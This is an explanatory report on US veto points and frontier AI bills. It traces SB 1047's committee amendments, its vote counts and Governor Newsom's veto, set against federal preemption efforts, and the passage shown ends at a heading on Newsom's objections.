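# US veto points and frontier AI bills, from SB 1047 to the federal preemption fights

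## Veto points, frontier AI bills and federal preemption

In the United States, a bill must pass committee and floor votes and be signed before it becomes law, and somebody can stop it at almost every stage. Political scientists call a stage where a bill can be stopped a veto point. Since February 2024, two kinds of proposals about artificial intelligence (AI) have run into veto points. Frontier AI bills would put duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually to reduce the risk of a catastrophe such as a major cyberattack. Preemption proposals would use federal law to displace state AI laws.

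California's legislature passed the best-known frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York each enacted a narrower law in 2025. In Washington, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and President Donald Trump pursued the issue through an executive order that December. By the end of November 2026, Congress had enacted neither a frontier AI law nor a ban on state ones. The veto points may have protected AI developers from new duties, protected state laws from Congress, or done both at different times.

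### Veto points and veto players

*Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut 1990), a standard source for the idea of veto points, compares Switzerland, France and Sweden, where doctors objected to national health insurance and to government control of their incomes. By 1970, Swiss politicians had failed to enact national health insurance, the French had enacted it along with controls on fees, and the Swedes had gone further and put all hospital doctors on salary. The strength of the profession does not explain these differences, because Swedish doctors lost the most even though they were scarcer than French or Swiss doctors and nearly all belonged to a single association.

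Decisions took a different route in each country. A Swedish cabinet with a secure majority could count on parliament to confirm its plans. In France under the Fourth Republic, majorities shifted and members of parliament could overturn cabinet decisions. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum. Immergut describes lawmaking as a series of decisions in different arenas, and veto points are the stages where a proposal might fail. On this account, an interest group's influence depends on its access to whoever decides at those stages.

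A formal vote is a real veto point only if the people voting might refuse. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021) adds, based on health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, that an opposition's ability to use veto points depends on how stable the party system is. Immergut also notes that political actors try to move a decision into whichever arena suits them. Preemption does this by moving decisions on AI regulation from fifty state legislatures to Congress. After it failed in Congress, first in the budget bill and then in the annual defence bill, Trump changed arenas again by issuing an executive order, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025) recounts.

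*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required for a policy change, whereas a veto point is a stage. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) lists the president, the House and the Senate as the veto players in the United States. A committee chair who holds up a bill controls a veto point but is not a veto player in this constitutional sense, since the full chamber could in principle act without the chair.

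A veto player agrees to a proposal only if they prefer it to the status quo, the law that stays in force if the proposal fails. A proposal can pass only if every veto player agrees to it, and Tsebelis calls the set of such proposals the winset. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. Suppose AI law is placed on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, and each player wants it as close as possible to a favorite point. If the law stands at 5, and one player favors 3 and the other favors 8, the first refuses anything stricter, the second refuses anything looser, and the law stays at 5. The same reasoning applies whether a proposal would tighten the law or loosen it. Tsebelis gives the example of budget deficits, where having many veto players is associated with continued high deficits in Italy and continued low deficits in Switzerland.

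The same scale shows what causes dilution, the weakening of a bill to get it past a veto point. Suppose the current law is at 0, with no duties, and the two players favor 4 and 8. Both prefer any law between 0 and 8 to no law. A third player who favors 1 would rather have no law than one stricter than 2. With that player added, a sponsor who wanted 8 has to accept a law under 2 or get no law.

The status quo in AI law has also changed. In early 2024 no state had a frontier AI law, so blocking a bill left developers without new duties. After California and New York had legislated, blocking a preemption bill in Congress left those states' duties in place. AI models also keep changing, regardless of whether the law does. Tsebelis takes no position on whether stability is good in general, but observes that the ability to change policy quickly is more valuable when an outside shock upsets an arrangement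 that used to work.

### The stages of a bill

California is a good example of a state legislature, because several of the main frontier AI bills began there. The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* sets out the order:

1. A member introduces the bill, and the Rules Committee of that house sends it to a policy committee that handles the subject.
2. The policy committee holds a hearing. It can pass the bill, pass it with amendments or vote it down, and passage takes a majority of the committee's members.
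3. If the bill costs money, it also goes to the house's appropriations committee. This committee can place it on the suspense file, a list of costly bills that it holds and later decides many at a time.
4. The full house votes. An ordinary bill needs 21 of the 40 senators or 41 of the 80 Assembly members.
5. The other house repeats the committee stages and the floor vote.
6. If the second house has amended the bill, the first house must agree to the changes. If it refuses, three senators and three Assembly members look for a compromise.
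7. The governor signs the bill, lets it become law without a signature, or vetoes it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, and a flow chart from the California State Assembly gives them 60 days to do it.

A bill that costs money and is amended in the second house therefore needs at least eight approvals: two committee votes and a floor vote in each house, a vote on the amendments, and the governor's approval. The process differs in other states. In New York, the governor can agree to sign a bill in return for a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first on agreed terms.

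The federal sequence looks similar but has a much higher hurdle in the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the usual stages are these:

1. A member introduces the bill, and the chamber refers it to one or more committees. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, and the chair picks the ones that get attention.
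2. The committee debates and amends the bill at a meeting called a markup, then decides by majority vote whether to send it to the full chamber.
3. In the House, majority party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Most come up under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds vote. The rest usually need a special rule from the Rules Committee, and after that a simple majority.
4. In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. Ending it takes a vote called cloture, usually with 60 senators in favor, and supporters may need 60 votes just to start considering the bill.
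5. Both chambers pass the same text.
6. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto, which rarely happens.

Sponsors of AI measures have tried to get around the ordinary legislative process by using reconciliation and must-pass bills. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority, though under the Byrd rule senators can have provisions unrelated to the budget struck out. A must-pass bill, such as the annual defence bill, is one that Congress passes every year or cannot let fail, so sponsors try to attach other measures to it.

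Much of the blocking in Congress happens without a recorded vote, so counting only recorded defeats misses it. A committee chair may never schedule a markup, or a leader may never call up the bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September 2026 several bipartisan AI safety bills were waiting for enough support to reach the floor, and that John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, did not expect AI talks to produce something to vote on.

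### What frontier AI bills require

Most frontier AI bills choose from a common stock of duties:

- Safety plans. The developer writes down how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks, and usually has to publish the plan.
- Incident reports. The developer tells a government office about dangerous events, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one.
- Audits. Outside reviewers check whether the developer does what its plan promises.
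- Liability. A public prosecutor can seek penalties from a developer that breaks the rules, or injured people can sue for damages.
- Bans on unsafe release. The developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 1047 contained such a ban.

Some of these duties burden companies much more than others. A required safety plan can be little more than paperwork for a company that already writes one, while a ban on unsafe release can keep a finished product off the market. Some federal proposals go beyond these common duties. One bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models, Roll Call reported, and another would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

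Most frontier AI bills use a compute threshold to identify the models they cover. The law applies to a model if its training used more than a set amount of computation, often 10^26 operations (additions, multiplications and the like). The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, though it doesn't show how dangerous a particular model is. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger notification and closer study, such as evaluations of what the model can do, and the results would determine which precautions the developer must take.

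Revenue thresholds are meant to spare universities and small companies that train large models from duties written for much larger companies. California's SB 53 uses both compute and revenue thresholds. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves its heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold can cover too many models or miss capable ones. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross the line. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 operations. As training methods improve, very capable models can stay under the line, and some already have. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of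 the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that this count includes the later stages of training, and a reply notes that Anthropic's largest models may still be above the line.

How much this matters depends on how the law is drafted. A duty on any company that has trained one very large model still covers that company, while a duty that applies to each model above the threshold misses smaller models. *Training Compute Thresholds* advises regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures. But if the threshold is set in a statute and no agency can change it, updating it takes another bill, which has to get through all the veto points again.

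### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides preemption into express and implied preemption, and implied preemption into field and conflict preemption.

In express preemption, the simplest kind, the text of a federal statute or regulation bars certain state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, has such a clause. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), it would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Such clauses often come with savings clauses, which list the state laws that survive.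 The FRONTIER Act's savings clauses cover, among other things, generally applicable law and protections for minors.

Even without an express preemption clause, field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left the states no room to regulate. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety, among other fields.

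Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both the federal and the state rule, or where the state rule is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. Under the second test, a state safety standard stricter than the federal one is preempted if Congress meant the federal standard as a ceiling, even if a company could meet both, but it stands if Congress meant the federal standard as a floor. In all these cases the Court treats the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone".

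Each kind of preemption therefore requires some federal law that displaces state law. An executive order, a written directive from the president, is not enough by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that an order has the force of law only where the Constitution or Congress has given the president the relevant power. A president can still tell federal agencies how to use the powers they have. Trump's December 2025 order does this through lawsuits against states and conditions on federal money. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, expected the order's immediate preemptive effect to be limited.

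### Restraint, deregulation and bills that do both

Each attempt gets two labels. The first describes how the proposal would have changed the law in force at the time. A proposal counts as restraint if it would have created a new legal duty or limit on AI developers, and as deregulation if it would have removed, suspended or barred such duties, including by stopping states from imposing them in future. The second label records the result: passed, blocked, diluted or delayed. A bill can have more than one result, since many bills pass only after being diluted. Neither label implies that a proposal was a good idea.

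Some federal bills need both of the first two labels. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 combined twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026) with a three-year preemption of state laws (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). If Congress never passes such a bill, developers avoid the federal audits and the states keep their power to legislate. Recording only one of these outcomes would make Congress look like just an obstacle to restraint or just a protector of state law, so the bill counts once on each side.

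Changes to the bill's text can alter how much it regulates and how much it deregulates. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan called in November 2026 for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. That would keep the bill's safety duties but remove much of its deregulation.

### Main events, February 2024 to December 2026

- February 7, 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
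- September 29, 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- May 22, 2025: The US House passes a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- July 1, 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act in New York.
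- March 20, 2026: The White House publishes a legislative framework for a national AI standard.
- June 4, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan publish their draft bill.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win control of the US House, starting in January 2027.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan publishes an outline that calls for floor preemption.
- December 4, 2026: Anthropic discloses that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

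## How California's committees amended SB 1047

SB 1047 needed ten approvals to become law, because each house of the California legislature sent it to two policy committees instead of one. It won the first nine between April and August 2024. Its author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, kept revising it during that time. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a record of the bill's history, lists ten amended versions, five in each house. Amendments in June made the bill stricter. Amendments in August, made as the bill left its last committee and perhaps as a condition of leaving, removed the proposed new regulator and most of the state's power to penalize developers before anyone came to harm.

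### What the bill required in June 2024

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June 18 hearing, describes the bill with the committee's amendments included. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered a model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune (further train) a covered model. The most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the main threshold, so the bill covered no existing model.

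Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to specify the tests that would show this and the conditions for a shutdown. "Critical harm" covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. Other harms of similar gravity were included too.

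The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause critical harm, and to put safeguards in place. From 2028, the developer would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After release, the developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

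The state attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A court could also award damages or order the model shut down or deleted, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The civil penalties had no such condition, and this became one of the main disputes of the summer.

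A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Government Operations Agency, funded by developer fees, would receive the protocols and incident reports, accredit auditors and advise the attorney general on violations. From 2027 it could change the compute threshold without a new bill, but not the $100 million cost threshold. Other provisions had less to do with catastrophes. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, developers and cloud companies would have to publish uniform prices, and the state would plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

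### Nine votes in five months

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Ayes | Noes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Senate floor | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
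| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| August 28 | Assembly floor | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate agreement to the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

These are FastDemocracy's counts. The *Assembly Journal* (2024), the California State Assembly's official record, confirms the Assembly floor vote and lists the members on each side. CalMatters (2024), a California news organization, reported that vote as 48 to 15, one fewer no vote than the *Journal* records.

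The zeros in the table make the bill look less contested than it was. Since passage requires a majority of all members, not voting has the same effect as voting no. In the Senate Appropriations Committee, five Democrats voted for the bill and the two Republicans did not vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). One senator voted against the bill in May, and nine voted against the final text in August, although that text required less of developers in most respects.

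The Senate left the bill's basic design in place. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, already describes safeguards for developers, duties for companies that supply computing power, a state oversight body and a public computing cluster. The exemption for developers changed more. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page that collects the official digest of each version, shows that the spring versions exempted a developer from most of the bill if it decided before training that a model would lack hazardous capabilities. The final Senate text required a developer seeking the exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such capabilities, and Wiener softened this in early June to "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have them.

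The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then abolished the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers had to judge a model's capabilities before training it, which was impossible. The committee quoted this complaint and accepted part of its logic, but responded by imposing the full set of duties on every developer of a covered model, which the Chamber did not want. The committee also made outside audits compulsory. It replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which arguably required only a developer's best effort, with a plain prohibition. It also closed a loophole that let a developer copy its own model onto other machines and treat the copy as an exempt derivative.

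The committee did make a concession to developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. These developers had feared having to build a permanent kill switch into their models, and the committee limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer itself controlled. Overall, though, the June amendments tightened the bill, which shows that a committee with the power to stop a bill can also use that power to strengthen it. The bill passed the committee with no votes against it.

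### How the suspense file works

The suspense file gives each house's appropriations committee a say over much more than cost. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Under the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *2025-26 Committee Rules*, a bill generally goes on the suspense file if it would cost $150,000 or more in any year. In the Senate the line is $50,000, according to the California Globe, so almost any bill that creates a new office will cross it.
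2. The committee holds a first hearing, where the author and witnesses may speak about the bill's fiscal effects. It then votes to move the bill to the file. SB 1047 went onto the Senate's file on May 6, by a vote of 7 to 0 in LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), and onto the Assembly's on August 7.
3. Committee members and staff discuss the bill in private with its author, other legislators and lobbyists. Chris Micheli, a lobbyist quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal, called the chair the most influential person in deciding which bills survive.
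4. On a day in May and another in August, the chair reads out the results. The committee takes no testimony, and the author need not attend. Each bill passes, passes with amendments, or stays in the committee and misses the deadline for a floor vote.

On August 15, 2024, Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, had 315 bills to get through. CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), shows how little of the bargaining over SB 1047 reached the public. Wicks announced that the bill would pass with the author's amendments "to change reporting and auditing requirements" and to narrow the CalCompute provisions. She did not mention that the amendments also eliminated the Frontier Model Division, set a new legal standard and limited penalties. She identified the vote only as "a B roll call" and moved on to the next bill.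 She said the text of most amendments would be available the following Monday.

Without a deal, SB 1047 could have stalled in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations. That day, the committee kept three of Wiener's other bills from advancing, on medical reviews, fire maps and street vendors, as well as a bill on AI-generated images and another on an AI research hub (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2024).

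An appropriations chair can defeat a bill by keeping it on the suspense file, however much support it has on the floor. The Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1, but the bill would still have died if Wicks's committee had held it. Holding a bill also means that nobody has to vote against it in public. Of the 2,403 bills that died in California's 2023–24 session, only 25 lost because a majority of lawmakers voted against them, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. In the summer of 2024, the two appropriations committees stopped about a third of the some 830 bills on their files. Lorena Gonzalez, a former Assembly Appropriations chair, recalled policy committee chairs asking her to kill bills they had not dared to kill themselves. She rejects the charge that the process is secretive, since anyone can read the committee's cost estimates and comment on them. But those estimates don't explain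 why a particular bill died.

A chair can also use the suspense file to get a bill rewritten. This happened in the same session to AB 2930, a bill by privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have banned discriminatory AI in housing, finance, health care and other sectors. KQED reported that the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment alone, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it.

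It is unclear whether Wicks made the August changes a condition of letting SB 1047 out of committee. The official record lists them as author's amendments, and Wicks voted for the bill on the Assembly floor two weeks later. Even under a friendly chair, objectors have leverage because the author has to satisfy enough people by a fixed date and cannot appeal to the floor. The committee's current rules let the chair send a bill with major policy changes back toward a policy committee. SB 1047 instead went straight to the floor, so the privacy committee, which had designed the board and the mandatory audits in June, never voted on the August text.

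### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, sent Wicks a "support if amended" letter on July 23, after the last policy committee had voted and before the suspense hearing. Anthropic agreed that companies had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's safety core, which required companies to publish a safety protocol and face some consequence if the protocol was bad. It objected to the state deciding in advance what a good protocol contains.

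Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. It had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It argued that a new agency with no experience building frontier models could easily require the wrong things. Anthropic preferred deterrence, in which companies would write their own protocols and be held liable if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe. It promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it had requested, and said that it "may or may not" support a bill with only some of them.

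Three weeks later Wiener accepted many of the requests. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* goes through the changes point by point. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, and presents the changes favorably, but the official digests match the overview on the main points.

| Subject | Text before August | Anthropic's request | Text after August |
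| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division under a board of five | Abolish the division | No division; an existing agency writes the rules and a board of nine approves them |
| False certification | Perjury, a crime | Remove perjury | Statement to the attorney general, with no new crime |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as one factor | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as one factor |
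| Action before harm | Civil penalties for violations in general | Only for a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Civil penalties only for imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Uniform prices | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Remove | Kept |

Reasonable assurance requires a developer to show in advance, though not with certainty, that its model will not pose an unreasonable risk. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct, and requires it to do what a reasonable person would have done in its position. A developer might test its model thoroughly and still not understand the model's behavior well enough to give an assurance. It would fail the first standard but could pass the second. Reasonable care is also the usual standard in American negligence law, so courts have long experience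 applying it.

As Calvin describes the amended bill, the state could still seek penalties before a catastrophe when a violation created an imminent risk, and a court could still issue an injunction against conduct that threatened irreparable injury. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) therefore slightly overstated the change when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The amendments also removed shutdown and deletion from the bill's named remedies.

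In one respect, Wiener's amendment nevertheless gave developers more than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a company that failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, even if nothing had gone wrong. According to Calvin, a company that neglected its protocol would face a civil penalty under the amended bill only if the neglect caused harm or an imminent threat.

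Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. It had wanted the Government Operations Agency to be able to raise the thresholds but not lower them, so that the agency could not expand coverage. The amended bill required the agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, and the CalMatters digest includes no such restriction. Calvin's list includes no change to the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic had hoped to extend to 15 days.

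A few amendments made the bill tougher. Annual audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, under binding rules, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face civil penalties. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, rather than only send them to the division.

### Repair or dilution

Wiener presented the August amendments as repairs. "We can advance both innovation and safety," he said in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), while conceding that not every stakeholder had got every change they wanted. Calling them repairs seems right for several amendments. The earlier text required developers to specify their tests before training, although testing is iterative and training can last months; the new text required a record of the tests before release. The amendments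 also dropped a uniform pricing rule that had little to do with catastrophes. The perjury penalty was never central to the bill, but it had alarmed people. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, had argued in a June letter with more than 100 start-ups that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". This was an exaggeration, because perjury punishes knowing falsehood, but removing the penalty answered the complaint without weakening the bill much.

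Removing the division is harder to describe as a repair. Ari Kagan, a cofounder of the AI company Momentum and a supporter of the bill, told CalMatters that it weakened the legislation. The attorney general would still bring cases, as in earlier versions, but the division would have reviewed developers' certifications every year and pointed out possible violations. After August, no office had that as its main job. In a tight budget year, an appropriations committee had an obvious interest in avoiding a new agency, even one funded by fees. The amendments to the legal standard and the timing of penalties had far less to do with state spending.

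The new limit on penalties is the clearest case of dilution. Anthropic's argument for deterrence depends on the prospect of liability after a catastrophe making companies careful beforehand. That may well work for a large company with a reputation to protect. It works less well for a developer that thinks a catastrophe unlikely or whose assets would not cover the damage, and no penalty can undo mass casualties. The privacy committee's June analysis had quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms before regulating would almost certainly be too late. The August bill still imposed duties in advance, but a developer that broke them would usually pay no penalty unless harm was imminent or had already happened.

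On balance, the legislature passed a diluted bill that placed real restraints on AI developers. The version that reached the floor still required a safety protocol, a shutdown capability, audits and incident reports, and it banned unsafe release. But the wording of the ban had narrowed, from whether a model "can cause or enable" critical harm in June to whether it "will cause or materially enable" such harm in August.

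### Supporters and opponents

In June, most of the registered opponents were trade associations. The opponents listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis include the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Land Title Association. No leading AI developer is listed under its own name. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its risky uses and would make developers liable for misuse they could not foresee. The Chamber of Progress thought it would entrench the largest companies. The committee's staff replied that the requirements were not onerous and applied only to developers who could spend $100 million on computing power for a single model.

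The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organization Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Supporters included AI safety groups such as Redwood Research, several small AI companies and the state council of the Service Employees International Union. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, both digital rights groups, said they would support the bill if the legislature amended it.

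By late August, the bill's public opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Y Combinator, according to CalMatters, along with Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher who advised President Joe Biden. They warned of compliance costs, especially for start-ups, and said that fear of liability would discourage the release of open-source models. The August amendments did not change Meta's position, and it repeated its opposition after the final vote. CalMatters listed Anthropic among the supporters, along with former OpenAI employees, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

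OpenAI and other critics also said that Congress, not a state, should regulate AI safety. Wiener agreed in principle, and said that a federal law would probably have made SB 1047 unnecessary. But he considered Congress paralyzed, and apart from its TikTok ban it had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s. If California had waited for Congress, developers would have had no new duties for the time being. This makes the argument for federal action hard to separate from the argument for the status quo, though some critics may have sincerely wanted a national law.

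In August, when SB 1047 was nearly through the legislature, eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which CalMatters called an unusual step. They had no vote in Sacramento, so they appealed to the governor, whose approval the bill still needed. It reached his desk on September 9.

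## Why the governor's veto of SB 1047 stood

Newsom had three weeks to decide on SB 1047. The deadline was Monday, September 30, according to CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which had opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed the bill the day before. If he had let the deadline pass, it would have become law without his signature, which doesn't happen often in California, according to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*. The legislature could still have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but neither house tried.

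### The votes an override needed

A vetoed bill goes back to the house where it began, so Newsom addressed his veto message to the Senate. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), an official list of returned bills, prints each message and then asks whether the bill shall "become a law notwithstanding the objections of the Governor". An override takes 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members. The final votes on SB 1047 compare with those numbers as follows:

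| | Senate | Assembly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seats | 40 | 80 |
| Needed to override | 27 | 54 |
| For the bill | 30 | 48 |
| Against | 9 | 16 |
| Not voting | 1 | 15 |
| Vacant seats | 0 | 1 |
| Result | 3 to spare | 6 short |

An override needs two thirds of all seats, so abstentions and vacancies count against it. SB 1047 won 48 votes in the Assembly, which was three quarters of the votes cast but only 60 percent of the seats. The California State Assembly's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) lists 79 members and one vacancy. To override the veto, supporters would have had to keep all 48 votes and gain six more from opponents or the 15 members who had not voted.

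Democrats had enough members to override the veto without any Republicans. CalMatters reported that they held 62 Assembly seats and 31 Senate seats. But at least 14 of the Assembly Democrats had not voted for the bill in August.

The legislature also had only about two months to return to Sacramento and override the veto before the two-year session ended on November 30. After that, Wiener could only start again with a new bill. The separate 60-day limit on considering a veto does not count days when both houses are in recess, as they were that autumn.

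### Why the legislature did not try

Even with six more votes in the Assembly, an override would have been unlikely. Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills the legislature sent him in 2024. CalMatters found that 170 of the 189 had passed both houses by more than two thirds, so the legislature could have overridden those vetoes if every member had voted the same way again. It did not try to override any of the 189. SB 1047 was among the other 19 vetoed bills, which had fallen short of two thirds in at least one house.

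Newsom vetoed another of Wiener's bills one day before SB 1047. It would have required the state to license pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices between insurers and manufacturers. The bill had authors from both parties and passed the Assembly 70 to 0 and the Senate 38 to 2. Wiener called this "a really, deeply bad veto" but didn't call for an override, so he had little reason to fight for one on SB 1047, which received 48 votes in the Assembly.

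The legislature last overrode the veto of a bill in July 1979, when it did so twice in 11 days, according to *Data on California Veto Overrides* by the lobbyist Chris Micheli. One bill gave state employees a retroactive pay rise, and the other restricted insurance sales by bank holding companies. In February 1980 the legislature also overrode Governor Jerry Brown's veto of a single budget item. Overrides were rare even then. Micheli counts five overridden vetoes of bills from 1957 to 1979, and several attempts during Ronald Reagan's last term as governor failed, half of them after passing the Assembly.

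Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at three California universities, told CalMatters that legislators avoid overriding vetoes to protect themselves. A governor who loses an override vote is likely to veto more bills, especially those by members who voted against him. The Democratic majority is also so large that its leaders can easily replace any one Democrat among the members they favor. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks legislators may welcome some vetoes because the governor kills bills they would rather not vote against.

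If Kousser is right, the count of 170 bills overstates how many overrides were possible. Members risk little by voting for a bill the governor will probably veto, and some who vote yes may not want it to become law. An override vote would reveal that. The same caution applies to the 30 senators who backed SB 1047 in August. There were enough of them for an override, but nobody tested whether all 30 would have defied a governor of their own party.

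Wiener said that by custom overrides "just don't happen" in the Capitol, and that legislators expect a bill's author to settle disagreements with the governor beforehand. He thought the legislature should occasionally override a veto on an important issue. Juan Alanis, a Republican Assembly member, thought it might be able to do so only a limited number of times. Any override would also need the support of the legislature's leaders, and both the Senate leader and the Assembly speaker declined to discuss one with CalMatters.

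Governors in other states also often veto their own party's bills. MultiState compared vetoes across the 2025 and 2026 sessions and found that six of the ten states with the highest veto rates had one party in control of both houses and the governorship. Colorado had the highest rate, at 7.98 percent, and California the second highest, at 3.31 percent, both under Democrats. These rates appear to be shares of all bills introduced, which would explain why they are much lower than CalMatters' 15.7 percent, a share of bills passed. Nationally, governors vetoed 4.4 percent of the bills that reached them.

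In California, the governor's veto has in practice been final for more than 40 years. Legislatures in some other states do override vetoes. In Kansas, a Republican supermajority overrode about two thirds of the vetoes of Laura Kelly, a Democrat. In Kentucky, where an override takes only a simple majority, Republicans overrode nearly all the vetoes of Andy Beshear, also a Democrat. Overrides can also happen under single-party control, as in Oklahoma, where the governor and legislature are both Republican. But of the ten states with the highest veto rates, only Kansas and Oklahoma had any overrides.

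In practice, a California sponsor like Wiener needs the governor's agreement, even though a two-thirds vote can override a veto. The sponsor has to get that agreement before the bill leaves the legislature, because nobody can change the text afterwards.

### Newsom's objections and the replies

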